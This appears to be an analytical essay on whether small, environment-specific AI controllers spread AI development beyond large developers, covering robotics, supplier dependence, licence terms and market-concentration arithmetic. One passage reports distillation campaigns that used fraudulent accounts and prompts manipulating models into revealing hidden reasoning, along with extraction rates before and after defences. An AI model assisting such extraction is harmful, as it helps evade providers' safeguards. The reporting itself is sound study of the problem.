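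Small models also have an advantage when a robot must react quickly. Gato's developers kept it small enough to control a robot arm 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each decision. The humanoid controller described earlier acts 50 times a second, so it has only 20 milliseconds. RT-2-X ran on a cloud service and sent its decisions over the network, which was fast enough for robots that needed three to ten decisions a second. A robot that has to catch itself when it stumbles can't wait that long. Faster chips will let larger models meet these time limits, but they will also speed up small models.

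When data are scarce, a general model usually does better, as the robot studies show, but better methods can help a specialised one. Jeen found that behavioural foundation models trained on small or poor datasets overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Lowering these estimates improved the models' results, and the benefit grew as the dataset shrank. For buildings with no records, Jeen designed a heating controller that first tries the actions with the most uncertain effects, then uses the results to plan. It worked in simulated buildings, where a few hours of poor control do little damage, but few people would let a large robot learn this way near human workers.

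Frequent change is harder for a specialised model to handle. Jeen found that behavioural foundation models trained on poor data and then trained further on better data performed no better than new models trained from scratch. If that holds more widely, the owner of a small model has to train a new one whenever the environment changes substantially. That is tolerable if the model trains in an afternoon on existing records, but not if it needs months of new recordings.

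General models have their clearest advantage when people give open-ended instructions. Suppose a warehouse manager types "put the damaged boxes by the door". A specialised model trained to carry boxes to numbered shelves would not recognise damage, so its developers would have to collect examples and retrain it. A general model pretrained on images and text from the web may already be able to recognise it.

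## What small models still take from large developers

A warehouse company that trains its own small robot controller still relies on larger companies for part of what goes into it. How much this matters depends on whether the company needs each input once or continuously. If a supplier withdraws a file the company has already downloaded, the company still has its copy. But if the robots send every hard decision to a large model over the internet, the supplier can stop them by closing the company's account.

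### From the first chip to a working robot

The table follows such a controller from the start of development to everyday use in late 2026.

| Input | Who usually controls it | What the company loses if the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, or a cloud company that rents them out | The ability to retrain, unless it owns a few cards |
| Pretrained weights, if it uses any | The developer that released them | Later versions |
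| Simulator | Often an open-source project, sometimes run by a large company | Updates and support |
| Training data | The company itself, once its robots are working | Nothing |
| Reward labels | Its own staff or software, or a large model | New labels, if a large model produces them |
| Coding assistant | Usually a frontier developer | Speed on the next project |
| Everyday operation | The company, on its own hardware | Nothing |

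UniMASK shows how independent a small-model project can be. Carroll and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so they didn't need anyone else's weights. For the harder maze, they got demonstrations from a simple control program with random noise added to its actions, and software calculated the rewards. But their simulator, MuJoCo, belonged to a large developer, DeepMind, which bought it in 2021 and soon made it free and open-source. Most users had previously needed a paid licence, so the purchase widened access. Microsoft Research also employed six of the paper's eleven authors.

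A real warehouse is harder because software can't tell from a robot's coordinates whether a box is damaged or badly stacked. Staff can watch recordings and score them, but using a large model is cheaper. The controller then learns to get high scores from that model, and the company needs the model again whenever it wants labels for a new task.

Coding assistants let small teams build software without large budgets, but make them more dependent on the assistant's supplier. The finished code keeps running whatever the supplier does. However, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product, and that wording covers writing code as well as copying answers. The rule poses little risk to a warehouse company, but more to a start-up that wants to sell a general model for robots.

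### Three kinds of small model

A small developer can train a model from scratch, fine-tune one whose weights are public, or train one on a larger model's outputs (distillation). Each choice exposes the developer to different risks.

| If the large developer… | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from released weights | Distilled from a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes its licence for weights | No effect | Usually affects only later versions | No effect, unless the large model is open-weight |
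| raises its prices | No effect, unless it also rents out the chips | Same as for a model trained from scratch | New training examples cost more |
| tightens its terms or closes the account | No effect | No effect on the copy already downloaded | No new examples, and perhaps a legal claim over the old ones |

A fine-tuned model is safest when the original has a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which the developer can't revoke for existing copies as long as users follow its conditions. Custom licences can be stricter. Meta's, for example, limits use by companies with very large numbers of users. The bigger risk is that the developer stops releasing weights and the last released version falls behind newer models. This matters for a product that has to compete with those models, but hardly for a controller that already works in a stable warehouse.

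For a company distilling a small model, getting permission to use a large model's answers is a bigger problem than paying for them. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, so even triple the price would be affordable. Anthropic can change its prices with 30 days' notice, and OpenAI can do so with 14 days' notice under the 2025 version of its services agreement. But a company that has already collected its answers doesn't need to buy them again, while a ban on using them could make the finished model unusable in a product.

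### What customers may do with the answers

Both companies let customers own the outputs they pay for, but neither lets them use those outputs to train competing models. It is less clear which other models customers may train on the outputs.

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train specialised tools such as sentiment classifiers and anomaly detectors. Its list of prohibited uses includes general chatbots and, with no exception, "Using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. Read literally, the ban covers the usual way of training the classifiers that the page allows. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that Anthropic's separate usage policy bars training on outputs without prior permission and explicitly mentions distillation.

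OpenAI states its exceptions more precisely. Customers may use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. They may also customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service.

Suppose the warehouse company has a large model label photographs of boxes as damaged or undamaged, then trains a small classifier on the labels. The classifier fits OpenAI's exception if only the company's own robots use it. If the company sells robots with the classifier inside, the exception no longer applies, and the company has to argue that its robots don't compete with OpenAI. It would also need that argument for a distilled controller, because choosing actions isn't classifying data. The argument looks sound for a machine that moves boxes, but it would look weaker if OpenAI started selling warehouse robots, a decision the small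 company can't influence.

### Disputes over distillation

Large developers routinely distil their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to competitors doing it without permission. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

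The accusations grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, as the headline of *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) indicates. By September, according to Cornelißen, it had attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July to Alibaba alone and named seven Chinese laboratories in all. These counts are Anthropic's own. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar case, in which operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing reasoning that the company normally hides. American companies also took their concerns to the authorities. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

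The dispute affects small developers who have never distilled anything. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the best open-weight models, which universities and small firms then fine-tune. If the accusations are right, some of those models' ability came from closed American models. Successful defences against distillation could then make the next open-weight models worse, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

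Those defences are improving. OpenAI described its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei, a software developer, objects that honest customers also lose out, because they pay for the reasoning tokens and reading them is often the first way to notice that an automated process is going wrong.

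Honest customers can also be suspected of distillation. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous poster on Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated tests had prompted the accusation. Cornelißen stresses that the story is unproven and that stolen access keys could also explain the accusation. Whether or not the story is true, automated testing can look like distillation, because both involve sending many similar requests and storing the answers. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rules.

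### How much the starting model matters

A developer who improves a released model through reinforcement learning depends on what the model could do beforehand. Training works by rewarding good answers, so the model has to produce some. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this intuition into a theorem about language models. They measure the quality of the starting point with a *coverage coefficient*:

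$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the best model that training could produce without drifting too far from the starting model. A large coefficient means the starting model almost never gives some answer that the best model gives often.

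Suppose a prompt has one good answer, and training should make the model give it almost every time. The coefficient is about 100 for a strong starting model that gives this answer once in 100 attempts, and about a million for a weak one that gives it once in a million. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any training method of the kind they study needs at least roughly this many samples from the model. The developer with the weak model may therefore need 10,000 times as many samples.

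However, the number of answers that somebody has to score need not rise in the same way. An existing method can learn from a modest amount of feedback even with a poor starting model, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues designed a method that needs little feedback and runs efficiently when coverage is good. So a poor starting model mainly increases the need for computing power, which small developers are also short of.

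Working step by step can reduce the running time. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and at each one the best model is four times as likely as the starting model to choose correctly. The coefficient is $4^{10}$, or about a million, for whole answers, but only 4 for single steps. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the smaller number can determine the running time. Their method has to return to an earlier point and try again, which is easy with text or a simulator but not with a robot that has dropped a box. A good simulator could therefore partly make up for a weak starting model.

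These proofs cover a simple class of models, roughly equivalent to training only a network's last layer, so the exact numbers may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments support the same general conclusion, though. OpenAI trained models on programming and defensive security tasks, first on examples and then with a little reinforcement learning. O'Shei reports that the models whose examples contained a larger model's exact reasoning still performed better after the reinforcement learning than those that had seen only summaries. The robot experiments described earlier used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but they also showed how much a model can gain from starting with web data.

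None of this applies directly to a small controller trained from scratch. The four-by-four maze has only four moves, so even random behaviour will try the right one a quarter of the time. The starting model matters more as the number of possible actions grows, and developers are also most tempted to start from somebody else's weights when that number is large.

### Calling a large model only when needed

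A company can also let a small model handle routine decisions and pass the difficult ones to a large model. Chen, Du and Mguni (2024), in *All Language Models Large and Small*, built a system called LONDI that uses reinforcement learning to learn which decisions are difficult.

LONDI has three parts: a small language model, a large one, and a *switch* that chooses between them at each step. The switch reads a description of the current state and selects a model, which then picks the action. If the switch selects the large model, it pays a fixed cost $c$. It learns to maximise

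$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\,(r_t - c\,g_t)\right]$$

which is the expected return minus the cost of the calls, with $g_t$ equal to 1 if the large model acts and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the switch. After enough practice, it should call the large model only where the expected gain is greater than $c$. Suppose the expected total reward is 70 with the large model and 40 with the small one, and $c$ is 10. The call is worthwhile. If the small model could expect 65, it would not be.

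Setting $c$ is difficult because performance can drop suddenly as it rises. On one task, the average reward was 73.3 at $c = 0.2$ but only 49.6 at $c = 0.3$. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version with a budget of calls. The switch also receives the number of calls remaining as input, and it is penalized for exceeding the budget. During training, this penalty works better than a strict ban on extra calls, because the switch can still learn that a call late in the task is valuable and save one for it next time.

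LONDI was tested in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a house with ten areas and up to 200 objects, and in BabyAI-Text, a grid world with doors, keys and boxes. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find its way through a hallway to the workshop to build an electrical circuit. As the budget shrank, LONDI concentrated its calls in the hallway, where a wrong turn would ruin every later step.

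The next table shows results for a task about animal lifespans. The last column gives GPU use as a share of the large model's use when run alone.

| System | Calls to the large model | Reward | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 5.00 | 77.6 | 100% |
| Budget of 4 | 3.96 | 75.3 | 91% |
| Budget of 3 | 2.82 | 72.3 | 88% |
| Budget of 2 | 1.72 | 70.6 | 85% |
| Budget of 1 | 0.83 | 65.7 | 83% |
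| Small model only | 0 | 43.3 | 78% |

With a budget of two, LONDI made 66% fewer calls and kept 91% of the reward. (Chen and colleagues write "almost 60%", but their figures give 66%.) LONDI used only 15% less of the processor, because even the small model alone used 78% as much as the large one. Across all their tests, Chen and colleagues report savings of up to 30%.

Learning where to switch was clearly better than switching at random. With half the usual number of calls, LONDI scored 0.72 on a mixture of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.44 for random switching and 0.87 for the large model alone. LONDI also scored higher than SwiftSage, which uses hand-written switching rules. The difference was small enough to be chance in ScienceWorld (0.72 to 0.68) but large in BabyAI-Text (0.87 to 0.43). SwiftSage's rules were written for ScienceWorld, so a company would have to write new ones for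 its own warehouse.

The number of calls to a large model is a poor measure of dependence on its supplier. With a budget of two, LONDI makes about a third as many calls as a system that always uses the large model, but gets 80% of the benefit. Its reward is 27.3 points above the small model's, while the large model's is 34.3 points above. If LONDI lost access to the large model, its performance would fall nearly as much as that of a customer who used the large model for everything.

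Sending only the hardest decisions to a large model protects a customer against price rises. Suppose a warehouse's robots make a million decisions a day and each call to a large model costs one cent. Sending every decision costs $10,000 a day, while sending the hardest 2% costs $200. If the price triples, the second bill rises only to $600. But if the supplier suspends the account, the robots fail at the hardest decisions. Anthropic, for one, accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension.

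No supplier could have switched off the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Both were versions of Flan-T5, a Google language model with public weights, and even the larger one had fewer than a billion parameters and could run on a gaming graphics card. A warehouse company could do the same by running an open-weight model on its own server as the large model in its system. No supplier could then switch that model off, but the system would perform somewhat worse on the hardest decisions.

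### Does small-model research feed larger models?

Carroll and colleagues admitted that their work "still encourages this trend" towards very large models, even though their own models were small. One explanation is that methods are easier to copy than computing power is to obtain. A small group tests several designs on a problem that needs little computing power and publishes the one that works. A large developer can then skip the failed designs and train the successful one on far more data. If the resulting general model outperforms the original, users have a reason to switch, and the small group has helped make its own model obsolete.

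UniMASK would be easy to use in this way. Carroll and colleagues published their code and presented the framework as a promising approach to "building general-purpose models", although they meant models for many tasks within one environment. Any large developer could build the GPT-style version they suggested and train it on a thousand environments instead of one.

The Decision Transformer, which UniMASK used as a baseline, is an example of a large company taking up outsiders' work, though an imperfect one because researchers at Google and Facebook had helped develop it. Published in 2021, it was a GPT-style network that used reward conditioning, and its developers trained a separate model for each game or task. A year later, Lee and colleagues extended the idea to many Atari games with a single network, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer described earlier. Igor Mordatch worked on both papers.

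Researchers building small models also use methods and models from large developers. UniMASK's masked training came from Google's BERT, and Chen and colleagues built LONDI from models that Google had released. If large developers had not released these methods and weights, both groups would have had less to build on.

Some small-model research may also be hard to absorb into a larger model. *Domain-specific LMs*, a position paper, argues that academics have spent too much effort on general-purpose models and the leaderboards that rank them, which excludes many researchers who can't afford to compete. It claims that general models often do worse in specialised fields, and urges academics to build and test models for particular domains. A hospital's test of whether a model reads its records correctly stays useful to that hospital whichever model performs best. A large developer could use the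 test too, though, so this work doesn't benefit only small groups.

Whether a new method narrows or widens the gap depends on how its benefit changes with scale. Suppose a small group has $10^{20}$ FLOP of compute and a large developer has $10^{26}$, a million times as much. A method that makes everyone's compute three times as effective improves both developers' models but leaves that ratio unchanged. If the method instead makes the small group's compute three times as effective and the large developer's thirty times, the effective ratio rises to ten million. The transformer seems to have widened the gap in this way, because its advantage grew with scale. The tiny puzzle networks may be a counterexample, because a larger version did worse.

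Researchers could test this by randomly sampling methods first published on small models and measuring how much compute each one saves at several scales. They would also have to track adoption, perhaps by recording which organisations used each method over the next three years, how much compute they used, and whether small groups got better results from the same budget. The leading labs have become so secretive that a count based on published work would probably miss much of what they had borrowed.

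## Who builds and uses decision-making models

Carroll and colleagues expected in 2022 that very large models might become the norm for sequential problems. By late 2026 they were the norm for software agents. In robotics they had only just begun to outperform specialised models, and in industrial control there was little evidence of their use.

### Robots

Researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works. Since 2023 the leading approach has been the vision-language-action model, a model pretrained on web images and text and then trained to output robot actions.

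The forecast was about half right. Foundation models became the norm for robots, but most recent ones have only 3 to 7 billion parameters. The largest robot policy in the survey is still RT-2 from 2023, with 55 billion. Some newer models have fewer than a billion, and one, VLA-Adapter, trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card.

Recording the training data for these models costs more than the computing, so they are harder to build than their parameter counts suggest. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. At an assumed $50 an hour for operators, collecting that data would cost $500,000, not including the robots. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) presents LingBot-VLA, which used about 20,000 hours. Kadam and Parsa note that academics often pretrain on the shared Open X-Embodiment collection, while most industrial models learn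 mainly from their developers' own data.

The table lists some of the main developers.

| Developer | Money behind it | How others get its models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | In talks at a value of about $20 billion | Downloads an early model, rents the newest ones |
| Skild AI | More than $2 billion raised | Buys software for factory robots |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Tests them as a partner, as Mercedes-Benz has |
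| Nvidia | Its own profits | Downloads them |
| Robbyant (LingBot-VLA) | Ant Group | Downloads them |

Start-ups can reach the front of this field, but only with a lot of money. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that former DeepMind researchers and academics founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. Skild raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 alone, according to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026). Smaller competitors also raise large sums, as *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reports.

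*Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026) cites a count of 1,009 investment deals in robotics and physical AI in 2025, worth $27.6 billion in total. The average deal was about $27 million, and Skild's January round was roughly 51 times that size. The deal count doesn't measure the number of model developers, since many robotics companies build machines or install other people's software.

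Several of the independent developers have ties to larger companies. Physical Intelligence lists OpenAI and Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG among its backers. Nvidia invested in Skild, which tested its newest model at Nvidia's Houston factory, as Crow (2026) reports in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*.

### Do robot companies train their own models?

Physical Intelligence (2026) wrote in February that, until recently, anyone building a robot for a real job had to write controllers, collect data and train models, because no ready-made model existed. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but two of its partners use fine-tuned versions of its models instead of building their own. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses. One Ultra robot worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy.

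The partners' recordings also went back to Physical Intelligence. When it added Weave's data to pretraining, the robots missed 42% fewer grasps and needed 50% fewer human interventions. This is the data feedback loop that Bommasani and colleagues imagined in 2021. Weave's robots improve, but so does the general model, which Physical Intelligence can offer to Weave's competitors.

A company that wants more independence can use π0, whose weights have been public since February 2025. In Physical Intelligence's own experiments, 1 to 20 hours of new data were enough to fine-tune it for a variety of tasks. Physical Intelligence offers its newest models through a service that opened to outside developers in October 2026. Customers upload their data, fine-tune a model and run it from Physical Intelligence's cloud.

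Nvidia gives away its GR00T models and has added one to LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, though it acknowledges that costly data, simulation and computing can still hold developers back. Giving models away makes sense for a company that sells chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an estimate that robots, cars and drones already bring Nvidia about $10 billion a year. Skild's sales in September were running at an annual rate of $100 million, about a hundredth of that, according to Popa (2026) in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*.

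### Language models start to control robots

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, turned out to be good at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By late November, language models held the top two places in the index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot model. Dedicated models still won some tests, such as the opening and pouring tasks in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

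This changes how likely the forecast is to come true, because people had expected general models to struggle most with robots. *具身公司的桌子要被掀翻了* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, divides a robot's software into three layers. The top layer plans the task, the middle one generates movements and the bottom one controls the motors. Robot-model start-ups had regarded the middle layer as theirs, but general models are now starting to generate movements too.

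Hao Wang of the start-up X Square Robot told 易 that some companies have given up training models and are waiting for larger developers to supply them. But his company still trains them, because Astra still lacks physical precision and much of what robots need to know has never been recorded. Zhongyu Li, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, expects value to move towards data and applications, which would leave less and less room for independent developers of robot models.

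The large Chinese language-model companies are acting as if Li is right. *梁文锋、闫俊杰、杨植麟，集体盯上机器人* (易, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were all seeking robotics researchers in early December. DeepSeek had also bought shares in Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid. In return, Unitree will prefer DeepSeek as its partner for adapting large models, other things being equal. *教完聊天教干活* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the stake at about $21 million and reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. A general model that worked on most of them could spread quickly.

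Smaller models still have a price advantage over large ones. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that, in a test by the data company Toloka, Astra cost about $5 per episode when it controlled a two-armed robot directly. If packing one order takes one episode, a robot that packs 100 orders an hour would cost $500 an hour. But the price of a given level of performance on language-model tests has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the same robot would cost $5 to $20 an hour in two years, which is comparable to a packer's wage in many countries.

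Small controllers may also remain in use, directed by a general model. Anthropic found that language models completed at most 5.5% of manipulation tasks when they had to work with low-level controls, and did better when they could call on pretrained robot policies. The humanoid controller that Wang and colleagues trained would fit well into such a system, because it handles balance and footing while something else chooses the task. A company that combined the two would own the controller and rent the general model. So far, though, Wang and colleagues have demonstrated their controller only in experiments.

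### Software and game agents

The forecast was right for agents that use computers. A few companies train the leading models and nearly everyone else rents them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces access to the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, and the cloud services of two hyperscalers, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

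Renting a large foundation model is attractive for office work because the work has no fixed environment. An agent might have to read an email, check a spreadsheet and then fill in a form on a website that changed last week. A model trained on one program could handle only part of that job.

Epoch AI reports that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The two American companies thus take about 91% of the revenue among these eight. Even if they split it equally, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the group would be above 4,100. The index for the whole market is lower because the group omits Google and many others, but counting companies would still give a misleading picture of who earns the money.

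The market for agents that can learn any game is separate from the market for computer opponents inside a single game. General models now lead at unfamiliar games. ARC Prize observed that one of them, Astra, turned each new game into a compact symbolic model of its rules and used that model to plan. In effect, it built its own small environment-specific model. The whole test run cost $19,000.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model practises a robot task five times in simulation and may keep only the notes and code it has written. A customer who lost access to the model could keep using this code if it works without the model. Large general models might write most environment-specific models, so environment-specific models could become common without making development less concentrated.

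Specialised models remain a natural choice for opponents in commercial games. Sony, for example, trained an agent called GT Sophy for its racing game *Gran Turismo* and released it to players in 2023.

### Industrial control and other fixed environments

Factories and power systems suit environment-specific models. A plant's equipment changes slowly, its owner already has the sensor records, and a controller for a chemical process gains little from web data. The table lists some systems that their developers have described publicly.

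| Environment | What the model does | Who built it | One of the largest AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Adjusts the cooling | Google and DeepMind | Yes |
| Google's AI chips | Arranges blocks of circuitry | Google | Yes |
| Amazon's warehouses | Coordinates robot traffic | Amazon | Yes |
| *Gran Turismo* | Races against players | Sony | No, but a very large company |
| A Japanese chemical plant | Operates valves | Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology | No |
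| Cars of many makes | Assists the driver | comma.ai | No |

The first three systems are successes for specialised models, but they do not spread development to more organisations. Google and Amazon had the data, the engineers and the buildings where the results could be used.

The chemical plant is a better example. Its controller came from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment that is not a small firm but does not develop frontier models. Yokogawa developed the learning method with a university. In 2022 the controller ran part of a plant owned by the chemical company JSR for 35 days. It handled a distillation process for which ordinary automatic control had not worked well enough, so operators had been setting the valves by hand. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year.

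The last example, Comma.ai, comes closest to what Carroll and colleagues had in mind. This small Californian company trains its own driving models and publishes them as part of an open-source driver-assistance system. But public roads are a very broad "environment", and such a project needs recordings from many drivers.

Specialised developers can also lose their independence. Covariant trained models for warehouse robots until 2024, when Amazon hired its founders and licensed its models. A count of developers would still have included Covariant, even though many of the people who built its models now worked for one of the largest firms.

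These six examples show that organisations outside the leading AI companies can build and use environment-specific models, but not how common such models are. Companies publicise newsworthy controllers and would rarely announce a routine one, such as a model that regulates the ovens in one bakery. The share of all automated decisions made by environment-specific models remains unknown.

### How much a small share can change

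A simple calculation shows what that share would have to be. Suppose large suppliers handle all the activity in a market, and a fraction $s$ of it then moves to $N$ small suppliers of equal size. If every large supplier loses the same proportion, each share shrinks to $(1-s)$ times its old value, and its square to $(1-s)^2$ times. The new index is

$$H_{\text{new}} = (1-s)^2 H_{\text{old}} + \frac{10{,}000\,s^2}{N}$$

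The last term is tiny when there are many small suppliers. With $s$ = 10% and 1,000 newcomers, it adds 0.1 points, so the table leaves it out. The table starts from an index of 2,500, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share that moves to small suppliers | New index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,450 | −2% |
| 5% | 2,256 | −10% |
| 10% | 2,025 | −19% |
| 20% | 1,600 | −36% |
| 30% | 1,225 | −51% |

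When a small share of the market moves, the index falls by about twice that percentage. A 10% shift would leave this market's index above 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration. Reaching that threshold would take a shift of just over 15%.

How much a 10% shift matters depends on how much large models increased concentration. If the index would have been 1,500 without them, they raised it by 1,000 points, and the small models undo 475 of those, or a little under half. If it would have been 500, they raised it by 2,000 points, and the same shift undoes about 24% of the increase.

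The assumption of equal losses matters too. In a hypothetical market, five suppliers hold shares of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which gives an index of 2,600. Small models then take 10% of all activity.

| Who loses the activity | New index |
|---|---|
| The largest supplier loses all of it | 1,900 |
| Every supplier loses a tenth of its business | 2,106 |
| One of the two smallest suppliers loses everything | 2,500 |

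The last case is plausible in robotics. A cheap controller for one warehouse competes most directly with specialised robot software. Developers of large language models would keep most of their customers because their models also write emails and code. Small models might then mainly hurt medium-sized robotics firms.

The formula also assumes that small models only take activity from existing suppliers, although they can also create new activity. Suppose large suppliers' robots move 90 million boxes a day, and small models let workshops automate the moving of another 10 million that people used to carry. The small models now have 10% of the market and the index falls from 2,500 to 2,025, even though the large suppliers' robots move as many boxes as before. More people are building and using models, but nobody has become less dependent on a large supplier.

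### Opposite verdicts from the same facts

The choice of what to count can matter more than any of these assumptions. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, published figures that support both sides of the argument.

| What is counted | Finding | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | More than 2 million | Widely spread |
| Downloads per model | The top 200 models receive 49.6% | Highly concentrated |
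| Downloads by type of developer | Independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39% | Spreading |
| Models adapted from another | More than 113,000 come from Alibaba's Qwen family | Concentrated at the source |
| Robotics datasets | Rose from 1,145 to 26,991 in a year | Spreading |

The growth in robotics datasets is the most encouraging of these figures for small developers, who usually lack data. SmolVLA, a robot model with 450 million parameters, was trained on 22,900 recordings shared by volunteers. But many of the independent developers behind the rising share of downloads compress, adapt or redistribute models that larger organisations trained, though this still gives them influence over what people use.

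The best way to measure development is to count the organisations that have trained a working model for a given job and could train it again. Each organisation should count once, and those that only fine-tune someone else's model should be counted separately. Counting models instead would give too much weight to anyone who uploads thousands of variants. It would also include many little-used models, since about half of those on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

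A measure based on training compute would have the opposite problem. If a thousand groups each trained a humanoid controller like the one Wang and colleagues built, they would together use about 80,000 processor-hours, a little over 1% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The measure would barely change, even though a thousand new groups would greatly change who can build robots.

The natural measure of use is the share of decisions or operating hours that each developer's models handle. Revenue is easier to find and is the right measure of who profits, but it misses companies that run their own models, because they don't sell those models. Download counts are also unreliable, because automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, while a factory can download a model once and run it for years.

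These measures can give very different results. In the warehouse whose robots send their hardest 2% of decisions to a rented model, the company's own small model makes 98% of the decisions, but the large supplier receives 100% of the payments for models. Neither share measures how much work would stop if the supplier closed the account. The LONDI experiments suggest it could be far more than 2%.
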